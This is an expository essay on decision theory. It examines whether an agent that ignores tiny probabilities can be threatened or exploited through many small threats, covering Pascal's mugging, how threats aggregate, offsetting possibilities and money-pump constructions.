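# Many small-probability threats against agents that ignore tiny probabilities

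## Why would an agent ignore tiny probabilities?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. Its standard advice is to weigh every possible outcome by its probability, however small. Some mathematicians and philosophers have proposed an exception for probabilities below a certain threshold, which the agent should treat as zero. This is called probability discounting, or Nicolausian discounting after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in the early eighteenth century. An agent that follows this rule can dismiss a stranger's threat of enormous harm when there is no evidence for it. It is less clear what the agent should do about a thousand such strangers, or about one stranger who splits a single threat into a thousand parts, if the probability of each threat or part is below the threshold but the total is not.

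### Expected utility

A prospect is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Utility is a number attached to each outcome, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the one constraint on it: of two outcomes, the one the agent prefers has the higher number. To get the expected utility of a prospect X, multiply the utility u(o) of each outcome o by its probability p(o), and add up the results:

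EU(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o)

An agent who maximises expected utility multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the largest sum. Kosonen illustrates this with charities in *Expected Value Fanaticism*. Charity A saves one life for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. Its expected number of lives saved is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the agent gives to B. Few people would object to that. But Charity Z has a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives, which also comes to 10. The agent should therefore prefer Z to A as well, and let one person die for a gamble that will almost certainly save nobody.

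The oldest defence of maximising expected utility is that it works well in the long run, because the average result of many repeated gambles is very likely to be close to the expected one. Kosonen (2022), in the doctoral thesis *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that this defence fails for tiny probabilities, where it is most needed. If the good outcome is improbable enough, it will almost certainly never occur in all the trials the agent will ever have, so the policy most likely to turn out best is to decline the gamble. The other main defence, which does not depend on repetition, is a proof that anyone whose preferences satisfy a handful of axioms acts as if maximising expected utility.

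### Pascal's mugging

The best-known case against the standard advice is a threat. In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007), a stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our simulated world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is an exponential tower of that many threes. The stranger's number, with one more arrow, is far larger still. The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, but every quantity in the mugging is finite.

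Yudkowsky argued that a threatener can make the threatened harm vastly larger while hardly making the threat less probable. One common formalization of Occam's razor halves a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit in its shortest description. A story about magic powers takes many bits to describe, so its probability is minute, but including the number 3↑↑↑↑3 adds very few. Yudkowsky gave the example of a probability written as a decimal point, then as many zeros as the Bible is long, then a 1. Multiplying that by 3↑↑↑↑3 still gives, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3. People laugh off such a threat, but Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to do the calculation faithfully would base everything it did on differences between minute probabilities.

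The philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned the threat into a promise and used smaller numbers. In Bostrom's dialogue, also called *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days in return. In the exchange quoted in the forum post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, Pascal puts the chance that the stranger can and will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶), and he values the ten livres in his wallet at one happy day. The offer is then worth 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days in expectation, compared with one for the money, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

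The arithmetic for a threat is the same, but with the signs changed. Suppose that meeting the demand lowers the agent's utility by c = 1 unit, that the threatened harm would lower it by H = 10¹⁸ units, and that refusing raises the probability of the harm by p = 10⁻¹⁶. For simplicity, assume that meeting the demand removes the danger altogether.

- Pay: −1
- Refuse: −(10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸) = −100

The agent pays. If it is far more sceptical and puts p at 10⁻³⁰, the threatener can name a harm of 10³², and the expected loss from refusing is again 100. In general, the agent pays whenever the expected loss pH is greater than the cost c of paying. If its utilities are unbounded, so that there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be, then for any p above zero some H is large enough to make it pay.

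An agent can resist this without giving up the decision rule by disputing p. One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that refusal might as easily save the victims as kill them, in which case p is zero. Another replied that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance, which is enough. A better objection, which Kosonen attributes to Baumann, is that bigger claims are less credible, and that the probability should fall faster than the stakes rise. If so, pH has a ceiling, and a bigger lie does not help. The economist Robin Hanson argued for something like this on the grounds that, in a world with a great many people, very few can be in a position to decide the fate of all the others, so one should give less credence to any story that puts one in that position. Kosonen responds by changing the stakes. If the stranger offers to prolong the victim's own life, Hanson's reason has much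 less force, because having control over one's own future is not so surprising. This does not refute Baumann's proposal, but the proposal needs credences to fall at just the right speed for every threat that anyone might invent, and it is hard to see what would guarantee that.

### Bernoulli's remark and the size of the threshold

Probability discounting is a blunter answer, and much older than the mugging. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it for what is now called the St Petersburg game, a puzzle he first raised in 1713. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and then pays the player $2ⁿ, where n is the number of flips. The player has a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = $1 to the expected payout, and there are infinitely many lengths. A player who maximises expected money should therefore pay any finite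 price for one game. Bernoulli observed that no sensible person would give even 20 coins.

Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli proposed as a solution that extra money matters less the more a person already has. This works for prizes in dollars, but it does not obviously work for a game whose prizes are days of life. Nicolaus had suggested instead that "cases which have a very small probability must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they add to the expectation. He added that the remark deserved a proper examination.

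Later writers put figures on "very small". In 1777, Buffon chose 1 in 10,000. According to *The St. Petersburg Paradox* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasoned that a 56-year-old man who believes himself healthy ignores the chance of dying within the next 24 hours, although mortality tables put the odds at only 10,189 to 1 against. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. According to Kosonen, this is the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old man's, which Condorcet supposed no one worries about. The philosopher Bradley Monton sets a much lower threshold, about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he is willing to neglect the possibility that a fair coin lands tails at least fifty times in a row. He also holds that the threshold is subjective within reason, so two sensible people may have different ones.

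With Buffon's threshold, only the first thirteen possible lengths of the St Petersburg game count, so the game is worth about $13. It is worth about $17 with Condorcet's threshold and about $50 with Monton's. These prices are all modest, and the choice of threshold hardly seems to matter.

The choice of threshold matters a good deal in the mugging. Buffon's and Monton's thresholds differ by a factor of 200 billion. Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger's promise a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, which is only five times smaller than Monton's threshold. Earlier in the dialogue, he puts the chance that the stranger has magic powers at one in a quadrillion. If he had used that figure for the whole promise, it would have been above Monton's threshold, and he would still have handed over his wallet.

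The reasons behind the figures are not strong either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Buffon inferred what people ought to ignore from what men of his age do ignore, which works only if everyday attitudes to risk are always rational. Condorcet's argument has the same gap.

Another difficulty, which Kosonen credits to Beckstead and Thomas, is that no threshold seems to exclude all and only the objectionable choices. In one of her cases, the devil visits someone with a year to live and offers ten happy years instead, with probability 0.999. Then he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them the chance of surviving is below 1 in 10²¹. An agent with Buffon's threshold does stop, but only after 9,205 trades, when its chance of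 living is barely above 1 in 10,000. It then refuses the next trade, which would lower that chance by only a tenth of a percent of its value. Kosonen suggests that a vague threshold might soften the problem somewhat, but vagueness would not make the earlier trades look any wiser.

### Required or permitted

Defenders of discounting disagree about how strong the rule is. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) holds that agents should discount very small probabilities to zero whatever the utilities are, because maximisers in these situations will "needlessly end up (with high probability) poor and on death's door". Nicholas Smith (2014) argues only that agents may ignore such probabilities. He claims that every lottery has some positive probability threshold below which a fully rational agent need not consider outcomes. His argument starts from the undisputed point that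 an agent may ignore outcomes of probability zero. Since no practical rule can demand infinite precision, ignoring outcomes within some margin of zero must also count as following the rule.

Smith's argument requires less than Monton's and supports a weaker conclusion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an agent who prefers to be more precise than necessary doesn't break Smith's rules, and may still pay a fortune for the St Petersburg game. Similarly, Monton's view implies that paying the mugger is a mistake, while Smith's implies that neither paying nor refusing is.

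Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes low objective chances, such as the chance of a long run of tails, from low credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world is. Bernoulli's remark was about low objective chances, whereas a victim's doubt about a stranger's magic powers involves a low credence. An agent could consistently round down one kind of probability and not the other.

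### Naive Discounting

The simplest exact version of the rule is the one that Kosonen calls Naive Discounting. The agent assumes that no outcome with a probability below the threshold t will occur, and then maximises expected utility:

EUₜ(X) = [Σ p(o) · u(o)] ÷ [Σ p(o)], where both sums run only over outcomes with p(o) ≥ t

The division is there because the remaining probabilities no longer add up to one, and it scales them up until they do.

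An agent with Buffon's threshold, t = 1 in 10,000, refuses the single threatener from before (c = 1, H = 10¹⁸ and p = 10⁻¹⁶). Paying still has a value of −1. Refusing leads to the harm with probability 10⁻¹⁶ and to nothing otherwise. Since 10⁻¹⁶ is far below t, the agent ignores the harm and values refusing at 0. Raising H to 10³² or 10¹⁰⁰ changes nothing, because H no longer appears in the calculation. But the protection ends abruptly at t. If the threatener's credibility is 1 in 9,000, the agent counts the harm in full, and a large enough H will make it pay, as before.

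The formula also depends on what counts as one outcome. A shuffled pack of cards can be in any of about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, each with a negligible probability, yet one of them is certain to come up. Kosonen suggests treating two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other, so that all the orders that make no difference to the agent count as one. This solves the problem for the cards, but not for a prospect with a very large number of outcomes that all differ in value.

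Naive Discounting has another defect. The agent is indifferent between having no ticket and having a free ticket with a chance below t of winning a million dollars, even though the ticket can only help. Likewise, it would see no reason to press a free button that made the threatener go away. Kosonen examines more elaborate rules, including Tail Discounting, which avoids this defect and has the agent disregard the extreme ends of a prospect. But for a single threat with a probability far below the threshold, Naive Discounting gives the answer its defenders want.

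Instead of discounting tiny probabilities, an agent could bound its utility, so that no outcome counts as worse than some fixed amount. A threatener then cannot make up for a low probability by naming a larger harm.

### One threat or all of them

The discussion so far has covered one threat from one stranger. Smith's threshold is set for each lottery and may vary between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relies on this to set aside the obvious worry that an agent might ignore half a million separate one-in-a-million events, when it would make little sense to ignore them all. But a threshold that varies by lottery helps here only once the agent has decided whether it faces one lottery or half a million.

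The same difficulty comes up in ordinary life. The forum discussion *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* includes a rough estimate that crossing a British road once without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of injury. That is well below Buffon's threshold and a little above Condorcet's. Someone who applied Buffon's threshold to each crossing would never look, even though the risk over a lifetime of crossings is far larger.

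Suppose many threateners approach the agent, and the probability of harm from each is below t. Under separate evaluation, the agent compares each threat with the threshold, finds each one negligible, and pays nobody. Under pooled evaluation, the agent first combines the threats into one prospect, whose outcomes are the total harms that might follow if it refused everyone, and applies the threshold to that prospect. The chance that at least one threat is real may then be above t, because small risks add up. Naive Discounting doesn't settle which procedure the agent should use, since the X in its formula can stand for refusing one threatener or for refusing them all.

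## When do many small threats add up to a serious risk?

Suppose that n threateners approach the agent, and that each threat has the same probability p of being real, meaning that the harm will follow if the agent refuses. Suppose also that the threats are independent, so that learning whether one is real tells the agent nothing about the others. The first threat is empty with probability 1 − p. The first two are both empty with probability (1 − p)², and all n are empty with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one is real is whatever remains:

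P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If some threateners are more believable than others, the agent multiplies their separate chances of being empty and subtracts the product from 1.

### How many threats it takes

When np is much smaller than 1, the formula gives almost exactly np. The true figure is slightly lower because np counts every case with two real threats twice, but the difference is at most (np)²/2. The total probability therefore reaches a threshold t after about t/p threats.

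If each threat has a probability p of 1 in a million and the threshold t is Buffon's 1 in 10,000, then t/p is 100. One hundred threats bring the total probability to 0.000099995, just below the threshold, and the 101st raises it above.

If the threats are much less credible, it takes more of them to add up to a serious risk. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives 10⁻²⁰ as an example of a probability that one is tempted to disregard no matter what is at stake. Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion is 50,000 times larger, so about 50,000 independent threats of this kind would together reach it, or roughly one from each resident of a small town. Reaching Buffon's threshold would take 10¹⁶ of them, more than a million for every person alive.

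Ordinary dangers, such as the road crossings mentioned earlier, add up much faster. The same post puts the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash at about 1 in 100, or roughly 1 in 5 million per trip for someone who makes 50,000 car trips. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's Mugging* gives the example of a risk of 1 in 5.2 billion per minute, which comes to about 1 in 100 per century.

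Naive Discounting applies t to each outcome separately, whereas these sums compare t with the chance of any harm at all. One harm is a different outcome from two, so with 101 threats at one in a million each, the agent counts the possibility of exactly one harm but still ignores the possibility of two, whose probability is about 1 in 200 million. Ignoring it makes little difference, since nearly all the risk is of a single harm. Applying t to each outcome matters much more if the threateners name slightly different harms, because "only the 37th threatener strikes" is then an outcome of its own, with a probability of about one in a million. Naive Discounting ignores it and all the others like it, even after the agent has pooled the threats. Tail Discounting avoids this problem because it adds up the probabilities of the worst outcomes before deciding how many to ignore. For the rest of this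 section, the harms are equally bad unless stated otherwise.

### Why dependence decides the matter

So far the threats have been independent. Suppose now that the agent faces a million threats, each with a probability of one in a million, and knows how they are connected.

| How the threats are connected | Chance of at least one harm | Expected number of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | about 63% | 1 |
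| All real or all empty | 1 in a million | 1 |
| Exactly one is real | 100% | 1 |

If the threats are independent, the chance that none of them produces a harm is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one harm. If instead either all the threats are real or none are, a million of them are no more likely to produce a harm than one is, though they would produce a million harms at once. And if the agent knows that exactly one of the million strangers has a bomb, it can be sure of an explosion even though it considers each stranger almost certainly harmless. Kosonen gives a similar, realistic example in which someone celebrates by shooting into the air above a crowd. The chance that the falling bullet hits any particular person is negligible, but it will probably hit somebody.

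The expected number of harms is one in every row because expectations add up whether or not the events are connected. So if each further harm is as bad as the first, an agent that maximises expected utility can ignore the connections. Its expected loss is H if it refuses everyone and a million times c if it pays everyone. It therefore pays if H is greater than a million times c, which is the same condition (pH greater than c) on which it would pay a single threatener.

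If an agent pools the threats and applies a threshold, its decision depends on how the threats are connected. Suppose H is two million times c, and the threshold is Buffon's. If the threats are either all real or all empty, the agent ignores the one-in-a-million catastrophe, values refusing at 0, and pays nobody. If exactly one is real, it counts the harm in full and pays everybody. If they are independent, it ignores only the outcomes with seven or more harms. It still expects about 0.9995 harms, so it pays everybody. If the agent evaluated each threat separately, it would pay nobody in any of the three cases.

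Suppose there are n threats, each with probability p of being real. The chance of at least one harm can be as low as p, if the threats are either all real or all empty. It can be as high as np if no two can be real together (or as high as 1, if np is larger than 1). Reaching a threshold t therefore takes at least t/p threats. This minimum is a good estimate of the number needed only if the threats are independent or mutually exclusive.

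A threatener can use the fact that expected utility simply adds. In the dialogue by Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, which continues Bostrom's, Pascal first protects himself by letting the mugger's credibility fall as the promise grows. He puts the probability of receiving x promised days of bliss at 1 in 10⁶ × (x + 1,000), and guesses that the mugger will promise x days with probability 1/2ˣ. The whole offer is then worth billionths of a day. The mugger responds by bringing friends. Whenever he promises x days, he says, 2ˣ others silently promise the same, and each is as credible as he is. The 2ˣ friends cancel the 1/2ˣ, so the expected value becomes a sum of terms of the form

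n ÷ [10⁶ × (n + 1,000)]

As n grows, these terms approach one in a million instead of zero, so the sum grows without limit. Pascal thinks the story about the friends is crazy, so he divides every term by 1,000 quadrillion, but the sum still grows without limit.

### Threats that need the same far-fetched fact

All of those friends claim to come from the same Seventh Dimension, and if there is no such place, they are all lying. A model can make this precise. Suppose that every threat requires the same far-fetched fact, and that the fact has probability r. If it is false, every threat is empty. If it is true, each threat is real with probability q, independently of the rest. A single threat then has probability p = rq, and

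P(at least one) = r × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

The part in brackets cannot be greater than 1, so the total never exceeds r, however many threateners turn up.

We can use the odds that Bostrom's Pascal gave if we assume, for illustration, that his figure for the stranger's magic powers is the probability that such magic exists at all. Then r = 10⁻¹⁵ and q = 1/10. Ten muggers bring the total to about 65% of r, and fifty bring it to over 99% of r. This ceiling protects an agent only if the shared fact is itself too improbable to count. An agent with Buffon's threshold can therefore dismiss any number of muggers, but Monton's threshold is only half of r, and seven muggers are enough to cross it.

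Kosonen makes the same point about dependence without the formula. She imagines a googolplex of people (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) facing Pascal's mugging. Even if they all pay, it is still improbable that any of them will get the thousand quadrillion happy days, because everyone's chance depends on whether the mugger has magical powers. If their chances were independent, she adds, the probability that at least one of them gets the happy days could be too high to discount.

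We can tell which situation the agent is in by imagining that one of the threats has just come true. With the figures above, seeing one mugger carry out his threat by magic would raise the probability of the next threat from one in 10 quadrillion to one in ten. Anyone who would then take the other muggers seriously thinks that their threats depend on something in common. One car crash, on the other hand, shouldn't much change a driver's estimate of the risk of the next trip.

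Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* illustrates the difference between the two kinds of long shot with a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children. In return for some pocket change, she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days' time. Such snow is extremely unlikely but consistent with everything we believe about weather, whereas interdimensional magic is consistent with nothing we believe. Kaczmarek calls an event outlandish if it occurs only in models of the world that the agent scarcely believes, and that together receive a tiny share of its credence. If a thousand warlords made promises that depended on different, unrelated freak weather events, there would be a fair chance that at least one would release the medicine. A thousand magicians would not give the agent a fair chance of anything, because the probability that at least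 one of them delivers can't exceed the agent's credence in the models where magic works.

The important word in Kaczmarek's definition is "together". If one threatener claims to be a wizard, another an alien and a third a minor god, their claims don't rely on the same fact, and the ceiling might be as high as the sum of the separate r's. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal replies that two stories which bend the laws of the universe are not independent, even if they bend them in different ways. That seems right, since someone who has just met a wizard should be more open to aliens. But then the relevant ceiling is the probability that the agent is badly wrong about how the world works, which may not be tiny. Few physicists would put the chance that present physics is mistaken about something fundamental below 1 in 10,000. The total stays lower than this because nearly all the ways in which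 physics could be mistaken would give the threateners no special powers. The agent has to estimate how many would, and it is hard to see how it could do so with any precision.

### Threats that offset one another

Hiller and Hasan call it irrational to discount a probability for being small, and want to keep expected utility as it is, with no threshold. They reply to the mugger that he has drawn attention to only half of the relevant possibilities. This reply is modeled on the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, according to which some other god might reward people who did not believe in the first one.

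In the dialogue, a stranger suggests that if Pascal keeps his wallet, one of the mugger's companions might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing. The mugger calls this outlandish, but Pascal sees no reason to think it less likely than the original promise. Pascal had considered neither possibility before the mugger spoke. The mugger made one of them salient, so Pascal included it in his calculation but left out its counterpart. According to Hiller and Hasan, a remote possibility can be ignored only if it has such a counterpart. If each unlikely outcome of paying can be matched one to one with an unlikely outcome of refusing that has the same probability and value, Pascal can ignore both sets.

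Applied to a threat, the argument needs two probabilities. Let p be the probability that refusing brings the harm H and paying prevents it, and let p′ be the probability that paying brings an equal harm, perhaps from some rival power that punishes people who give in, and refusing prevents that. Paying is the better choice only if

(p − p′) × H > c

If p and p′ are equal, the harms drop out, and the only remaining difference is that paying costs c.

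Whether the risks from several threateners accumulate or offset one another depends on their demands. If each wants a coin and doesn't care what the others get, the agent can remove the whole risk by paying them all, and the t/p rule gives roughly the point at which that risk becomes serious. Suppose instead that each of 101 threateners has a rival who will do equal harm, with the same probability of one in a million, if the agent pays that threatener. The chance of at least one harm is just above Buffon's threshold whether the agent pays everyone or no one. The agent can't ignore the risk, but paying doesn't reduce it, so it may as well keep its money. In an intermediate case, a thousand threateners each insist that the agent pay nobody else. The agent can satisfy only one of them, which reduces the total risk from about 1,000 in a million to about 999 in a million. To decide whether to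 pay, the agent therefore needs to know how much of the risk its payments would remove, as well as whether the total exceeds the threshold.

Hiller and Hasan accept that many small risks do not offset one another. Pascal's car emits greenhouse gases, which might conceivably make the world better but are more likely to make it worse, so on balance they count against frivolous drives. The mugger then divides a single danger into many vanishingly improbable possibilities. He might knock Pascal out ten and one quadrillionth of a second from now, or ten and two quadrillionths, and so on. Pascal steps back rather than ignoring them all. The stranger explains that moving away makes each possibility less likely, and that there is no matching set of possibilities in which moving away gets Pascal knocked out. An agent that maximises expected utility can therefore consider each possibility separately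 and still get the right answer, whereas an agent that ignores probabilities below a threshold would have to combine them first.

For the mugger's magic, the symmetry has to be nearly exact. In the earlier example of a single threat, with c = 1, H = 10¹⁸ and p = 10⁻¹⁶, refusing is better only if p′ is at least 99% of p. If the threatener raises H to 10³² and p stays the same, p′ must match p to within one part in 10¹⁶. No one can estimate credences that precisely. Unless the agent has a reason to treat the two possibilities as exactly equal, a large enough H will make the difference between them outweigh c.

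Hiller and Hasan's reason is that Pascal has no grounds for favouring one set of possibilities over the other, even if one is in some objective sense more likely. One objection is that the mugger has given his word and the imaginary rival has not. They reply that the mugger's word counts against him. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that he has superpowers, given that he is asking for a wallet, depends on how likely someone with superpowers would be to ask for one. If someone with superpowers is a thousand times less likely to ask than an ordinary swindler, the request makes it about a thousand times less likely that the mugger has them.

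This is a good reason to think that p is very small, but it doesn't show that p and p′ are equal. If the stranger does have the powers and says he will punish refusal, he seems at least slightly more likely to punish refusal than payment. Unannounced rivals may be so numerous that p′ is larger than p. In that case the agent should refuse, but if H is large enough, it should also give up almost anything it owns to avoid handing over five dollars, which is no less fanatical than paying.

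Other writers doubt that such cancellations are reliable. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, finds it "suspiciously convenient" to suppose that exact symmetries always cancel out tiny probabilities of infinite value. If the symmetries are not exact, an agent that lets such probabilities determine its choices will spend its time looking for tiny asymmetries. *Surreal Decisions* (2021) analyses Pascal's wager with surreal numbers, which allow infinite quantities to be compared and added. It concludes that, once there are many possible gods, the right bet depends crucially on how much credence the agent gives to each. An agent that gives rival gods equal credence has made a substantive judgement about them. Hiller and Hasan themselves allow that Pascal should perhaps pay if the two sides are unequal. They also note that Yudkowsky, in the original *Pascal's Mugging*, denied that this kind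 of reply resolved the case, although he had no satisfactory resolution of his own.

The LessWrong entry on *Pascal's Mugging* reports Peter de Blanc's proof that expected utilities are undefined for an agent that has unbounded utilities and gives some probability to every computable hypothesis. Such an agent has no totals to compare for the two sides. Matching the possibilities one to one does not by itself solve this, because infinite lists can be matched in more than one way. An agent might face an endless list of gains, each worth 1 in expectation, and an endless list of equal losses. If it pairs the first loss with the first gain, the second with the second, and so on, everything cancels. If it pairs the first loss with the second gain, the second with the third, and so on, the first gain is left over. The agent would need a reason to prefer the first pairing.

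The symmetry is most believable for threats that depend on magic or unknown gods, where the agent has hardly any evidence about what paying would do. Those threats are also the most likely to share a far-fetched premise, which would keep their combined probability low however many there were. If a thousand blackmailers have ordinary means and unrelated motives, there is no such limit on the chance that at least one is serious, and there is usually some evidence about whether paying him would help.

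## Can an agent that dismisses each threat separately be exploited?

"Exploitation" could mean three things for an agent that compares each threat with its threshold separately. Threateners might get money out of it. It might suffer harms that it could have avoided by giving up little, whether or not anybody profits from them. Or somebody might lead it, one trade at a time, into a position that it would never have chosen outright. The agent is safe from the first as long as each threat stays below the threshold, but it is not safe from the other two.

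### Threateners get nothing

The agent gives no weight to any of the threatened harms, so it pays no one, whether it faces one threat or a thousand.

An agent that maximises expected utility with unbounded utilities is much easier to exploit. Hájek and Jackson point out in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that, even without a mugger, such an agent seems to have a reason to give wallets to one stranger after another in a stadium crowd. Each stranger might, with some tiny probability, repay the gift with an astronomical reward. The agent therefore seems to have this reason unless the chance that some strangers would punish the gift offsets it.

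Kosonen opens her thesis with a case in which Satan offers Pascal a coin flip. If it lands heads, Satan will create a thousand googolplex happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, and then Satan will return with the same offer. The coin is so biased that, over all 20 million offers, the chance of even one head is one in a googolplex. Pascal maximises expected utility, so he accepts every time, and humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years. An agent with any of the thresholds proposed so far would refuse the first offer. *An offer you can't refuse* recommends Smith's version of discounting on similar grounds, since malicious gambles can exploit agents who follow standard decision theory but can't exploit Smith's agents in the same way.

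### Harms that were cheap to avoid

Refusing also has a drawback. In an invented example, the agent again faces a million independent threats, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being real, and uses Buffon's threshold, t = 1 in 10,000. The harm H is 1,000,000 units. Each threatener demands c = 0.1 units and is sincere, meaning that paying him removes the risk. To keep the example simple, the threats do not depend on the agent's policy, so the same million people would make equally credible threats whether or not the agent had a habit of paying.

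| | Each threat | All million threats |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of refusing | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Cost of paying | 0.1 | 100,000 |

An agent that maximises expected utility pays everyone, but the agent with Buffon's threshold refuses them all, because each threat's probability is a hundred times smaller than t.

There is a 37% chance that none of the threats is real, in which case the agent has saved 100,000 units by refusing. But there is also a 37% chance of exactly one harm, a loss ten times as large as the total payment would have been, and a 26% chance of two or more. The agent would still refuse if each threatener asked for only a millionth of a unit, even though it could then remove the whole danger for one unit in total.

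Calling this exploitation is a little odd, since the threateners gain nothing. The example doesn't need their demands either. The agent would behave the same way if it owned a million valves, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a flood and each costing 0.1 units to replace. Its mistake is neglecting cheap precautions. It keeps 100,000 units by refusing the threateners, but that is only a tenth of what it should expect to lose.

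### Selling risks to the agent

Somebody can profit from the same habit by selling risks to the agent. Suppose a seller bears many small independent risks, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 1,000,000 units, and offers the agent 1 unit to take over one of them. The expected loss from that risk is 10⁻⁵ × 1,000,000 = 10 units, so on average the agent loses 9 units by accepting and the seller gains 9. But 1 in 100,000 is below Buffon's threshold, so the agent ignores the possible loss and accepts what looks like a free unit. It accepts the seller's later offers for the same reason.

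After 100,000 deals, the agent has collected 100,000 units. It has a 63% chance of having suffered at least one loss, and a single loss is ten times what it has collected. Its expected losses are 1,000,000 units, so on average it ends up 900,000 units worse off.

The forum post *Is Rationality Maximization of Expected Value?* defends accepting a single deal of roughly this kind. It argues that everyone should take a gamble with negative expected value if the chance of a bad result is small enough, and that people who fly or drive to work take such gambles every day. The examples are not very convincing, because most people who drive to work presumably think that getting there is worth the small risk of a crash, in which case the expected value is positive. The post also points out that someone who takes 99 gambles, each with a 1% chance of going wrong, has only a 37% chance of getting through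 them all unharmed.

The most similar published example to the seller's offer in philosophy is in Pruss (2023), *Some problems with neglecting small probabilities*. He imagines an offer with two possible results, one with a probability just above the threshold and one just below it. With Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, the agent would have a 1.1 in 10,000 chance of getting a penny and a 0.9 in 10,000 chance of a year of torture. It counts the penny and ignores the torture, so it accepts. Pruss finds this absurd, and he adds that an agent willing to neglect a probability of 1 in 10,000 should also neglect the difference of 0.2 in 10,000 between the chances of the penny and the torture. He considers only a single offer. An agent that accepted it 10,000 times could expect to earn about a penny and would have a 59% chance of at least one year of torture.

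Kosonen describes a series of gambles, Discounter's Ruin, in which each gamble looks good to the agent but the series as a whole does not. She sets the threshold for ignoring a probability unrealistically high, at just below 1 in 100. The agent first accepts a 1% chance of $10, at the risk of losing a cent. If it wins, it can stake the $10 on a 1% chance of $10,000, and if it wins again, it can stake the $10,000 on a 1% chance of $10 million. The agent accepts each gamble because a 1% chance is above its threshold. But the chance of winning all three is one in a million, far below the threshold, so the agent ends up pursuing the kind of long shot that the rule was supposed to make it ignore.

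### Is it a money pump?

An agent that dismisses each threat separately can't be exploited in the strict sense. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* requires that an otherwise rational agent end up paying for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what decision problem it faced. In *Levi on money pumps and diachronic dutch books*, Rabinowicz describes arguments of this kind as ones where the agent acts to its "guaranteed disadvantage" against a bookie who knows no more than it does. The seller of risks meets the knowledge condition, because the agent knows every probability as well as he does. The agent could even know that 100,000 offers were coming and, if it kept judging them separately, accept them all. But its disadvantage isn't guaranteed, because it has a 37% chance of ending up with 100,000 units and no losses.

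A sure loss matters to these arguments because the agent can't then be excused as having taken a reasonable gamble and been unlucky. This agent's loss is not certain, but it can hardly use that excuse. If the seller continues to 1.2 million deals, the agent collects 1.2 million units, which would cover one loss but not two. The chance that it has suffered at most one loss, and so is no worse off than when it started, is about 1 in 12,500. This is below the agent's own threshold, so by its own rule it should treat that chance as zero.

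Kosonen discusses another scheme that stops just short of a sure loss. As an illustration, suppose that the agent has a ticket for a prize of a billion units, and that its chance of winning is one in a billion less than 1 in 10,000. The agent regards this ticket as worthless. It values a ticket with a chance of exactly 1 in 10,000 at 100,000 units, so it will pay nearly that much to swap. The swap adds only a one-in-a-billion chance of winning, which is worth 1 unit in expectation. Kosonen calls the general scheme "arbitrarily close to pure exploitation", but she does not consider it the most serious problem for discounting. The agent at least gets something for its money, and an agent that maximises expected utility without a bound is also open to schemes that come arbitrarily close to a sure loss, as Pascal's mugging shows.

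Strict money pumps do exist for agents that discount small probabilities. Pruss sketches one in a comment on his own post. With illustrative figures and Buffon's threshold, it works like this:

1. A gamble gives a 4 in 10,000 chance of winning 10,000 units and a 2 in 10,000 chance of losing 50,000. Both chances are above the threshold, so the agent values the gamble at 4 − 10 = −6 and refuses it.
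2. The seller offers a contract instead. He will roll a die, and the agent will get the gamble only if the die shows 1 or 2. The chance of winning is now 1.33 in 10,000, which still counts, while the chance of losing is 0.67 in 10,000, which does not. The agent values the contract at about 1.33 units and buys it for 0.67.
3. The seller rolls the die. If it shows 1 or 2, the agent holds a gamble that it considers worse than nothing. If it shows anything else, the agent has paid 0.67 units for nothing. The seller offers to cancel the contract and return the price, less a fee of 0.1, and in both cases the agent accepts.

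The agent is now 0.1 units poorer whatever the die showed, and the seller can start again.

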